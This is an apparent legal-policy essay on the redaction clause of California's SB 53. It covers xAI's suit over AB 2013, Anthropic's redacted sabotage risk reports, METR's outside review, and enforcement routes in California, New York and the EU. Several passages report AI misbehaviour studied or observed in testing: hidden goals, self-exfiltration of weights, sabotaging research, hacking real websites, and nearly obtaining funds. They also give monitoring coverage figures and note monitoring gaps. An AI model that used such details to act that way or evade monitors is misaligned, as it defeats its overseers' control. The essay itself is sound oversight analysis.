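A law like SB 53 with no right to redact would fall somewhere between the two cases. Developers would know the rule before they wrote their documents, as Monsanto did after 1978, but like the tobacco companies they would get nothing in exchange except permission to stay in business. A newer decision from the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, favors the state. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the drug industry's trade association challenged an Oregon law that required companies to report on drug prices. Oregon could publish what they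 reported, except for trade secrets, and it could publish even those if the public interest required it. It had never done so, according to the property-law blog inversecondemnation. The district court still found a taking, but the Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that none of the *Penn Central* factors supported the claim. Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented on another point, agreed with the majority on the taking claim because Oregon's trade-secret law had long included a public-interest exception, so no company could reasonably expect absolute secrecy there. The association asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that the ruling would leave drug makers unable to claim a taking at all (PhRMA, 2026).

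California therefore may not have needed a redaction right as broad as the one it enacted. But the right makes a takings claim very hard to bring, since a developer can hardly complain that the state forced it to publish a secret it was free to redact. Sokhansanj (2026) calls such provisions a "safety valve" in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, a LawAI commentary. The trade-secret ground doesn't cover an outside testing firm's secret method, so the firm could still object if the Act led a developer to publish it.

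The clause may also make it harder for the Legislature to require disclosure later. By allowing developers to withhold trade secrets, California has given them a reason to expect confidentiality, much as Congress did for Monsanto between 1972 and 1978. If the Legislature repealed the clause and ordered developers to publish the passages they had redacted, the developers would have a stronger takings claim than if the clause had never existed. A disclosure requirement that covered only information created after the repeal would be less vulnerable to such a claim.

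### xAI's suit against the training-data law

Another California law, AB 2013, has no exemption for trade secrets. The law, which Newsom signed in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary covers twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to systems released since 2022.

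*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes AB 2013's exemptions, which cover systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and defense systems made available only to federal agencies. Each exempts a type of system, and none lets the developer of an ordinary chatbot withhold a fact because it is a trade secret. SB 53 lets a developer redact such a fact and explain the redaction, but under AB 2013 the developer's only protection is the word "high-level", which the statute doesn't define.

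xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Attorney General Rob Bonta in federal court on 29 December 2025. The complaint called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company made three claims: that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, that it compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, and that it was unconstitutionally vague. It asked the court to declare the law unconstitutional and permanently bar Bonta from enforcing it, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) reports. The day after suing, xAI published a short disclosure that in its view revealed no trade secrets, but it argued that full compliance would require more.

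The state replied that xAI had no standing to sue, that the law required only general descriptions, and that the company had not named any secret it would have to reveal. It also described the summaries as factual product information that helps people compare AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without suing. Sokhansanj argues that if the Attorney General accepts those fairly general documents, xAI will struggle to show that compliance destroys anything valuable.

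On 4 March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case proceeded. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, gives a detailed account of his order. He held that xAI had standing because it had disclosed as little as it could and the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. On the takings claim, he accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described the industry in general terms and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its data-cleaning methods were distinctive. He found the vagueness claim undeveloped and noted that xAI freely used the word "dataset", which it claimed was unclear, in its own complaint.

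The judge's reasoning on xAI's takings claim suggests that a developer defending a redaction in court would have to identify the trade secret and show how it differs from what the industry already knows. A statement such as "Our evaluation methods are proprietary" does neither, so it would probably fail as xAI's complaint did.

Bernal wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning on its speech claim, but not a likelihood (quoted in MLex, 2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and Bernal paused the district court case in the meantime. In its opening brief in May, xAI argued that the state had put forward no interest other than "consumer curiosity", which wasn't enough (MLex, *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court*, 2026). In its September reply, the company added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what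 data to collect.

Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges appeared skeptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Judge Danielle Forrest also asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so AB 2013 remains in force and no court has finally decided any of xAI's claims.

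### The free-speech objection

The takings argument concerns the loss of a secret. The First Amendment objection is broader, because it applies even to information with no commercial value: the government generally may not force anyone to speak, and a company has speech rights too. How much justification the state must offer depends on which of three tests the court applies:

- **Strict scrutiny.** The state must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. xAI wants this test, which laws often fail.
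- **Intermediate scrutiny.** The rule must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Bernal applied this test because he thought AB 2013 probably regulated commercial speech.
- **The *Zauderer* test.** This is the most lenient, and takes its name from a 1985 Supreme Court decision. It covers purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures, which must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. California argues for this test, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label.

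Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI on free-speech grounds could threaten SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, though a ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably threaten them less.

A right to redact answers only part of this objection. It lightens the burden and helps the state argue that SB 53 demands no more than necessary, which matters under both of the more lenient tests. But a developer must still publish a framework and a report on the subject the law requires, and if it redacts anything, it must also publish its reasons. If a court applied strict scrutiny because of what the law makes companies discuss, it might strike the law down despite the redaction clause.

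SB 53 is also harder than AB 2013 to defend as a consumer label. Bernal reasoned that facts about training data help people choose between AI products. A transparency report about a particular model can also help them choose, but a framework describes how a whole company manages the risk of mass death, and few people consult one before choosing a chatbot. A developer could compare the framework requirement to the law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which required social media companies to report how they moderated certain kinds of controversial content. The Ninth Circuit ruled against that requirement because it forced the companies to reveal their opinions on contested political questions. Whether AI might kill large numbers of people is also contested, and a framework has to explain how the company approaches that question.

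The state has a good answer, though, because SB 53 lets a developer choose its own thresholds, write in its own words, and add that it considers the whole danger exaggerated. Critics object that this freedom lets companies publish very little, but it also makes the Act easier to defend as a requirement to disclose facts about existing practices.

The reports that go to Cal OES are easier to defend. According to PPC Land's account of the March order, Bernal distinguished laws that require reports to the government from laws that make a company address the public directly, which generally face strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. In its petition, PhRMA says *Stolfi* applied intermediate scrutiny to requirements to report to the government about specific products. An incident report about a particular model would probably qualify for that standard. The internal-use summary is less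 certain to qualify, because it may concern a model that the company has never sold.

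## What developers have redacted since January 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published at least four risk reports in 2026 with passages marked as removed. It wrote them under its own voluntary policy, so they are evidence of how a company redacts under rules it sets itself. They don't show what OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI redact, or how any developer applies SB 53's redaction clause.

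### Anthropic's two sets of rules

The clause applies to Anthropic's frontier AI framework, announced on 19 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with the Act. The framework describes how Anthropic evaluates risks such as cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of a model, and how it would respond to a safety incident. In its announcement, Anthropic praised the Act for leaving developers flexibility in how they carry out safety measures.

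The risk reports come under a different document, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls its "voluntary framework". The policy has its own section on publication and redactions, and Anthropic can change the policy at will. The company issued version 3.0 in February 2026 and had revised it four times by 8 July.

The Act's notice and retention duties don't apply to voluntary reports. The distinction between voluntary and required reports is slightly unclear for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model links to a redacted risk report. If the card serves as the transparency report under the Act, someone could argue that the linked report is part of it. That argument is weak because the card itself presents the model's evaluations, and Anthropic wrote the risk report to keep a promise under its own policy.

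The risk report also disclosed more than the Act requires. Most of it concerns the use of Claude inside Anthropic, and the Act requires developers to send their findings about internal use to Cal OES in a confidential summary.

### Five redactions in one report

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, published on 10 February 2026, assesses whether the model might act on its own in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, such as falsifying safety research or copying its own weights to an outside server. Anthropic concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible". The public version has 53 pages and five marked redactions.

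Anthropic explains at the start that it removes text if publishing it might directly increase the risk of misuse, or might reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The second reason is broader than the Act's trade-secret ground, since plenty of commercially sensitive information isn't a trade secret, but it is also stricter in that Anthropic commits to weighing the public benefit, which the Act doesn't require.

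| Footnote with the redaction | What Anthropic is arguing at that point | Ground given |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The model makes too many mistakes to hide a secret goal through many tests | Intellectual property |
| 8 | Filters and spot checks would catch most attempts to poison the training data of future models | Intellectual property |
| 10 | Claude is unlikely to sabotage research at other AI developers | Intellectual property |
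| 15 | Opus 4.6 is similar enough to Opus 4.5 for experience with the older model to count | Intellectual property |
| 19 | A second employee must approve access to the model's weights | Public safety |

Each footnote is a single sentence, such as "Some content redacted here for intellectual property protection." Readers can see where Anthropic removed text and the reason it gives, but not what kind of information is missing or how much. SB 53 requires a developer to describe the "character" of a redaction as well as its justification, so a notice this short could be challenged in a document that the Act covers. Anthropic does mark every cut where it occurs, which the Act doesn't clearly require.

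The redaction in footnote 15 matters most to the argument. Anthropic had already deployed Opus 4.5 widely without seeing signs that it was pursuing hidden goals, and it reasons that a similar model probably isn't pursuing them either. This works only if the two models are similar. Anthropic writes that they differ "to a moderate degree in several ways" but that the differences are small enough for the comparison to hold. It redacts what follows, so readers have to take the similarity on trust.

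The redaction in footnote 8 matters less. Anthropic says in the main text that it runs only "a limited set" of automatic filters, over much but not all of its training data, so readers know the protection is partial, though not what the filters look for. Anthropic rates this data review as a moderate safeguard and relies more on its finding that the model has shown essentially no motive to corrupt its successors, so its conclusion would hold even if the filters were mediocre.

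The redaction in footnote 19 is even easier to justify. Anthropic lists ten controls that protect its model weights and redacts information about one, the rule that a second employee must approve access. It leaves the other nine unredacted, including hourly logins for staff with privileged access and a ban on unapproved software. Knowing exactly how the approval works might help a thief, and few readers need that detail to judge the company's security.

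Footnote 10 is the least informative. It follows the words "We address these briefly here" at the start of a discussion of other AI companies, so a reader can't tell what kind of fact is missing.

### An outside reviewer with the full text

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, read all five redacted passages. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) considers the scope of the redactions, the reasons given for them, and whether they reasonably balanced Anthropic's interests against society's interest in transparency. It also considers whether the redacted text bore on any of METR's disagreements with Anthropic.

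It broadly accepted all five. Publishing any of the passages, it found, would impose costs on Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It did have some reservations:

- One of the four passages that Anthropic had labeled as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive.
- A better label for the fifth would have been "public safety and operational security".
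- Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage at little cost.

Two of these points would matter more under the Act. Commercial sensitivity is not one of its five grounds for redaction, and it does not allow developers to redact more than necessary. A redaction that a well-informed reviewer considers reasonable could therefore still violate the Act. The label on the fifth passage matters less, because the Act has a separate cybersecurity ground that would probably cover that passage.

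Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions, partly in a shared Slack channel. But METR's official review began on 11 February, a day after the report came out, so it couldn't have stopped a bad redaction from reaching the first public version. Anthropic then revised the report in response to METR's comments, which is why METR (2026) published two versions of its review on 12 March.

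Anthropic chose METR as its reviewer. For a pilot report on an earlier model, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it had "solicited" METR's review, and METR (2025) found the report's redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. For Opus 4.6, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review or veto its publication. METR disclosed these terms and wrote that it wants to limit the company's control to redactions in future. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would at least have been noticeable.

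METR made one change at Anthropic's request, rewording a criticism to reveal less about how scale and training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the same comparison that footnote 15 interrupts. Partly because of what Anthropic had told it privately about those changes, METR thought they might be too large for the older model's good behavior to offer strong assurance about the newer one. The public didn't have that information and had to trust Anthropic on this point. METR doesn't say whether the redacted passage contains the same information. It classed the disagreement as minor and agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, though it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

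*Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk*, a LessWrong post about the pilot report, called this arrangement "a great way to do risk reports without leaking sensitive information". The writer was also reassured that METR had interviewed an Anthropic employee to verify many of the company's claims. This seems reasonable, since a reader who can't see a passage is better off if a competent outsider has seen it. But the company picks the outsider and can block the result.

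### Larger cuts later in the year

Anthropic's later redactions are harder to assess. The table of contents of its broader Risk Report for February 2026 lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", without its title. It comes just before an appendix on the security of model weights, so one guess is that it covers a related subject.

METR reviewed that report's section on the danger of AI systems automating AI research, and published its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) on 8 May. According to the review, METR had no specific redactions to judge this time. Anthropic had instead put some of the evidence in a nonpublic supplement, which it showed to METR. For an ordinary reader, the effect is much the same as a redaction, except that there is no visible gap in the text.

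In April, Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, with nearly the same redaction notice as in February. The February notice covered information that would "directly increase" the risk of misuse, but the April notice dropped the word "directly". Almost any fact about a safeguard's weaknesses could indirectly help someone misuse the model, so the new wording gives Anthropic more room to redact, whether or not it intended that.

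Anthropic's August report followed a run of cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also included some details about gaps in its monitoring only in the unredacted version. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's cybersecurity content, explains that Anthropic wanted to keep those details out of search indexes and training data. Training on them might give a model information about where it isn't monitored. This concern is sensible, and a developer could probably justify such a redaction under the Act on cybersecurity or public safety grounds.

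Anthropic had been more open about its monitoring in February. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* disclosed that an automated supervisor checked at least 10 percent of the code edits and commands that Claude made for more than 90 percent of Anthropic's employees. The company admitted that employees rarely looked closely at the commands they approved, since the overwhelming majority were harmless. It also published the supervisor's test results, including that it caught 91 percent of 187 simulated attacks. These details could help someone evade the supervisor, but they could also help readers judge how well it worked.

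The August report also contains the largest redaction of an event. Anthropic redacted one incident in full, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had asked a Claude model to review the report, and it published the review, which described the incident as important and publishable in some form. Claude is Anthropic's own product, so this hardly counts as outside review, but it would be useful to know why Anthropic didn't act on the objection it published.

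An independent person could settle the matter by reading the passage. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, may request an outside review of the report but has not done so. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) says the trust should "at minimum" request one next time. The company's policy also provides for review by an independent third party, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this applies only if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high threshold, and Anthropic itself deems the report "significantly redacted".

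Anthropic has also announced that it is giving a METR team "employee-like access" to evaluate the safety of its systems, and that it is in early discussions with other organizations. Evaluators with that much access could presumably read redacted material, but someone would have to assign them the separate task of judging the redactions.

### Gaps without a footnote

Anthropic privately told METR several things that it left out of the *Sabotage Risk Report*, and METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published them. Some became public only because METR mentioned them. Anthropic had used a Claude model to scan its training environments for anything that might reward a model for seeking power. It reported that the scan had failed for "a small minority" of them, which METR's review gives as 4 percent. Anthropic also told METR that its tests of whether the model could secretly carry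 out a side task had methodological problems, and that the model probably performs worse than reported. Neither detail has a redaction notice because neither was in the report.

Anthropic's reporting of a staff survey is more troubling. To show that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet do an entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic wrote in the risk report that 0 of 16 employees believed the model could be made to do so within three months. METR pointed to a fuller account in the system card. Three of the 16 had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. Omitting the changed answers from the risk report affects how much weight a reader would give the survey, whereas METR found that the redacted passages did not greatly influence its conclusions.

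METR also graded each of the report's 15 claims, which is the nearest thing to a score for the report's completeness. It rated the information as sufficient for 14 claims and gave no rating for the other, but it found significant problems with the reasoning behind 7 of the 15. On these grades, the report's main weakness is its analysis rather than missing evidence. But METR had far more help in reading the report than the public did, and it withdrew or downgraded some complaints after Anthropic answered its questions privately, so an ordinary reader has less to go on than the grades suggest. The grades also cover only this one document.

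The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of secrecy. Anthropic's reports contain redactions partly because they are long and specific. Mowshowitz counted 186 pages in the August report. Readers may learn less from a vaguer framework with no redactions than from a report with five. Mowshowitz wrote that the August report had made him moderately more positive, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

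Members of Congress have run into the same difficulty. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked real websites during tests, Representative Greg Casar led a demand for more information. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) listed questions that the company had not fully answered. One was whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents it had found in a review of 141,006 test runs were the only ones. Others were about what the models' reasoning showed and how close one model had come to obtaining funds. A redaction notice wouldn't have alerted anyone to these unanswered questions.

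## Who can check a redaction, in California and under other laws

METR read the passages that Anthropic had removed from its February report because Anthropic invited it to. SB 53 gives outsiders no right to see redacted text. No official approves redactions, the public has no procedure for contesting them, and the Act doesn't expressly require a developer to give anyone the unredacted copy, even the Attorney General.

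Suppose the invented company from the earlier example, whose framework sets a threshold of 60 percent on a virology test, blacks out the number and writes in the notice that publishing it would endanger the public. The explanation is wrong, since the number helps nobody make a weapon. But readers can't tell, because they would see much the same notice if the company had removed a dangerous laboratory step.

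California law offers some indirect ways to check such a redaction. The Attorney General can demand the text or sue over a noncompliant document or a misleading statement, and an employee can report the company. Each of these depends on someone suspecting that the redaction is unjustified.

### Demanding the unredacted copy

The Attorney General's power to demand documents comes from the Government Code, not from SB 53. Section 11180 and the sections after it let the head of a state department investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction and subpoena documents before filing a lawsuit. Since only the Attorney General can recover penalties under SB 53, a large developer's redactions are almost certainly within his jurisdiction. He doesn't need proof of a violation first, because the California Supreme Court held in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961) that an investigative subpoena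 is valid if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is reasonably definite, and the information is relevant. If the company refuses, he can ask a court to order it to comply.

In the example, an investigator who compared the full paragraph with the notice would see the problem within minutes. The five-year retention duty helps because a subpoena can't recover text the company has already discarded.

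But an investigator needs a reason to look and the time to do it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported in early September 2025 that the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, expected to need eight staff at about $2 million a year and could not absorb the cost. When the department made that estimate, the bill also required it to receive incident reports. After legislators gave that job to Cal OES, the committee put the cost of any new enforcement staff in the "low hundreds of thousands of dollars at a minimum". That might pay for one or two lawyers, who would also have to enforce the rest of the Act.

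A subpoena doesn't make the redacted text public either. The Government Code generally forbids investigators to disclose private business information they obtain this way, except in court and a few other settings. The Attorney General could conclude that a redaction was unjustified but not worth a lawsuit, and readers might learn nothing about it.

### The penalty for a noncompliant document

A large frontier developer that fails to publish a "compliant document" risks a penalty of up to $1 million. The Attorney General could argue that the framework in the example is not compliant because it lacks the required description of how the company defines its thresholds. This argument is fairly weak, since the company could probably have left the number out of its framework from the start.

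The Attorney General would do better to argue that the clause permits only "necessary" redactions, so a document with an unnecessary redaction doesn't comply. The company could answer that removing a detail the law never required can't make a compliant document noncompliant. But on that reading, the list of grounds for redaction would restrict very little, because most of the detail in a framework is optional. The Attorney General probably has the stronger argument, particularly because courts must construe the Act liberally.

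Even if he wins, the penalty has several gaps:

- **Smaller developers.** A frontier developer with $500 million or less in revenue may redact its transparency report but faces no penalty under the Act for abusing the right. This matters little in practice, because its report need contain only basic facts such as the release date and supported languages.
- **Destroyed copies.** As the California Legislature enacted it, the penalty section covers noncompliant documents, forbidden statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own framework. Discarding the redacted text after one year doesn't clearly fall under any of these, unless the company had promised in its framework to keep it.
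- **Size.** For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The Act doesn't specify whether ten bad redactions in one document are ten violations or one.
- **Publication.** The Act provides for a penalty but doesn't expressly let a court order the company to restore the text.

California's Unfair Competition Law might fill the last gap. It allows the Attorney General and district attorneys to sue over any "unlawful" business practice, which can include a breach of another statute, and a court can order the practice to stop. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's own penalty, but SB 53 preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law". A district attorney could therefore argue that an improper redaction is an unlawful practice that a court should correct. A private person could make the same argument only if the violation had cost them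 money or property, which a redaction in a framework would rarely do.

### Misleading statements

A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A large one also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Blacking out a number isn't in itself a statement, and nobody who sees the gap will think the text is complete. But the notice is a statement, and the text around the gap may contain others.

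The ban is most useful against the visible text around a redaction. Suppose the company writes that it applies "strict" thresholds and blacks out a threshold of 95 percent, a score hardly any specialist reaches. The hidden number would be good evidence that the visible sentence is misleading.

A false reason in the notice is harder to punish, because the falsehood has to be material. In a document covered by the Act, a mislabeled redaction like the one METR found in Anthropic's February report would probably not change what a reader believed about the danger. If the company had cited public safety to hide an embarrassing threshold, the false reason would matter more, since it would stop readers from asking about the threshold.

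The ban's good-faith exception also requires a company to have been reasonable, so a sincere but careless belief isn't enough. A company would have a strong claim to the exception if it had taken legal advice or had shown the passage to an outside reviewer who accepted the label.

This exception applies only to the ban on misleading statements. A redaction must be necessary, whatever the company believed, so an honest mistake could excuse the wording of the notice but not the redaction. The Attorney General would presumably ask for a small penalty in such a case, because the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

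### Employees who have seen the text

Some of a company's employees know what it removed, which outsiders have to guess. A covered employee can report a redaction to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that it is unjustified and therefore violates the Act's redaction clause. They don't have to show that anyone is in danger.

The protections are fairly strong once they apply. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order temporary relief during the case, and it must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees into silence. The employee can also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to anyone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official solely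 to report a suspected violation, so the company couldn't easily sue an employee for handing over the redacted passage.

The people who know about a bad redaction may not be covered employees, since most of a developer's staff are not. A safety researcher who wrote the redacted paragraph would probably qualify, but the lawyer or communications manager who redacted it probably wouldn't. Employees who aren't covered can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, which SB 53 expressly preserves for reports about violations of the Act.

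Outside evaluators have less protection. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Bennett, 2025) describes a July draft that protected contractors as well as employees. The draft also barred developers from using contracts to stop outside organizations that worked on catastrophic risk from giving the Attorney General evidence of a violation. The enacted Act has neither protection. An evaluator in METR's position, which had read the redacted text under a nondisclosure agreement, would clearly have benefited from the draft. It could now face a breach-of-contract claim for reporting a bad redaction, although a court might refuse to enforce an agreement that conceals a violation of law.

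Employees also have to think a redaction is worth reporting. Someone may risk their career to report a model they believe could kill thousands of people, but they are less likely to do so over a redacted percentage. The anonymous internal channel that large developers must run may suit such redactions better, since the company can restore the number in the next version of the document without a lawsuit.

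### The access that SB 1047 would have given

The California Legislature had already approved a more direct check in *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required the developer of a very expensive AI model to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and send that same copy to the Attorney General. This protocol was the forerunner of the frontier AI framework. The developer would also have had to give the Attorney General access to the unredacted protocol "upon request".

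Under that rule, the Attorney General could have asked for the 60 percent threshold on the day the company redacted it, without opening an investigation or arguing about the reach of a subpoena. The Public Records Act did not apply to a protocol disclosed to him this way, so the public still couldn't have obtained it from his office.

SB 1047 would also have required each developer, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year and let the auditor see any unredacted materials needed for the audit. The developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the audit report and show the Attorney General the full report on request.

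The retention rule was stricter too. The developer had to keep the unredacted protocol and the dates of any revisions for as long as the model was available, plus five years. A company could not have discarded a passage while the model was still available. SB 53 may allow that if its five years run from first publication.

SB 1047's grounds for redaction were similar to SB 53's but not identical. They were public safety, trade secrets and information that state or federal law made confidential. The bill had no separate grounds for cybersecurity or national security, though a developer could have justified many such redactions on public safety grounds. It also defined trade secrets by reference to the Civil Code, which SB 53 does not do.

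A developer would have found it harder to avoid redaction by writing vaguely, because the protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. A promise to "define thresholds with the help of outside specialists" would not have met that standard.

SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 in two ways. SB 1047 did not require a developer to explain its redactions, so readers might have seen only a black bar. Its civil penalties also applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, which an improper redaction would rarely do. But SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask a court for an order against the developer. SB 53 provides a penalty for an improperly redacted document but no express power to have it corrected.

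In his veto message, which Bennett quotes at length, Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. The message doesn't explain why SB 53, written for a governor who wanted evidence about AI risk, left out the Attorney General's access to the evidence behind a redaction.

### What changed in the drafts of SB 53

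The Senate Judiciary Committee described an early version of SB 53 that protected whistleblowers and set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. That version did not require developers to publish safety documents, so they had nothing to redact. Wiener added the publication requirements in July 2025, after the Senate had passed the bill.

| Version | Redaction clause | Internal-use assessments | Outside audits | Public-records exemption |
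|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July, as Wiener amended it | Five grounds, notice, five-year retention | Published, with redactions | None | None |
| 16 July, with the committee's amendments | The same | Published, with redactions | Yearly from 2030 | Incident reports, employee reports, audit summaries |
| 5 September, substantially as enacted | The same grounds, extended to smaller frontier developers | Confidential summaries to Cal OES | None | Incident reports, internal-use assessments, covered employees' reports |

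The redaction clause was therefore in the bill from the time it became a transparency measure, and the clause's five grounds never changed. In a statement that Bennett reprints, Wiener's office said developers would publish their protocols "in redacted form to protect intellectual property". Neither the July nor the September text included SB 1047's rule on access to the unredacted protocol.

The outside audit came closest to replacing it. Bennett argues that the public should not expect developers to assess themselves without independent oversight. The committee's amendments gave the auditor access to all materials produced to comply with the Act, which would have included redacted passages. The auditor also had to report any part of the protocol too unclear to test for compliance. The audit was meant to check compliance rather than redactions, but an auditor who read the full protocol would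 at least have known what the public version lacked.

The committee delayed the requirement until 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the market. It approved the bill 9–0 over the technology industry's objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

Legislators removed the audits from the bill within eight weeks. The Assembly committee's analysis of the 2 September text no longer mentions them, and its next analysis lists their removal among the recent amendments. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which released a weakened bill on 29 August, probably removed them. By 5 September, legislators had also made the internal-use assessments confidential, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and added the good-faith exception to the ban on misleading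 statements.

The public record doesn't show who asked for each change. In the San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) quotes Wiener's communications director, who attributed the changes to discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said in an interview that he could not recall many of the details.

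Winshell reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that he also asked the committee for its records, and that it released letters from dozens of organizations but withheld any direct communications with Wiener's office. The committee cited an exemption that allowed it to withhold them but did not require it to.

Some of the lobbyists' objections appear in published letters. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected to the notice duty in August or early September, arguing that even a description of a redaction's "character and justification" could expose business strategies or weaknesses. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies also opposed that duty, and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the internal-use summaries sent to Cal OES.

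These letters are consistent with industry pressure for more secrecy, and several late changes to the bill did increase secrecy. But the letters don't prove that a particular company or association had the audits removed or the internal-use assessments made confidential. In its letter of support, Anthropic praised the bill for applying "trust but verify" through disclosure, but by then the bill no longer required outside verification of companies' disclosures.

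### New York's regulator

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a guide from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, repealed and replaced the original article. Parts of the new text follow California's almost word for word, including a finding that safety will depend on developers "taking due care". To the extent that New York's redaction rules also follow California's, they leave the same decisions to the developer.

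New York's law differs from California's mainly in who administers it. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will run the scheme and enforce some of its provisions against large developers. The state's Attorney General can enforce others. The department can also pass incident reports to the Attorney General, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

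A permanent office may notice a pattern that a prosecutor with many other cases would miss, such as a company redacting the same type of result in every report. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) also has a section on rulemaking authority. If that authority extends to redactions, the office could specify what a company must include in a notice. California has no agency that could do this. Cal OES may write regulations only to recognize federal reporting standards, and the September 2025 amendments deleted the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a large developer.

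New York's penalties also rise for repeat offenders. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, each a tenth of what the original law allowed, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with* California law. A developer that kept using an improper redaction could therefore face three times California's maximum.

### The European Code of Practice

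In the European Union, a regulator gets the full text without asking for it. The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework for managing the most serious risks and a report on each model that poses them. It gives both to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company may not redact these copies unless a national security law requires it to.

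The public receives less under the code than in California. A company that follows it publishes only summarized versions, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks. The company may remove material to keep its safeguards effective or to protect "sensitive commercial information". The second ground is broader than SB 53's trade-secret ground and would cover the passage that METR found to be commercially sensitive but not intellectual property. The code doesn't require companies to justify each removal to readers.

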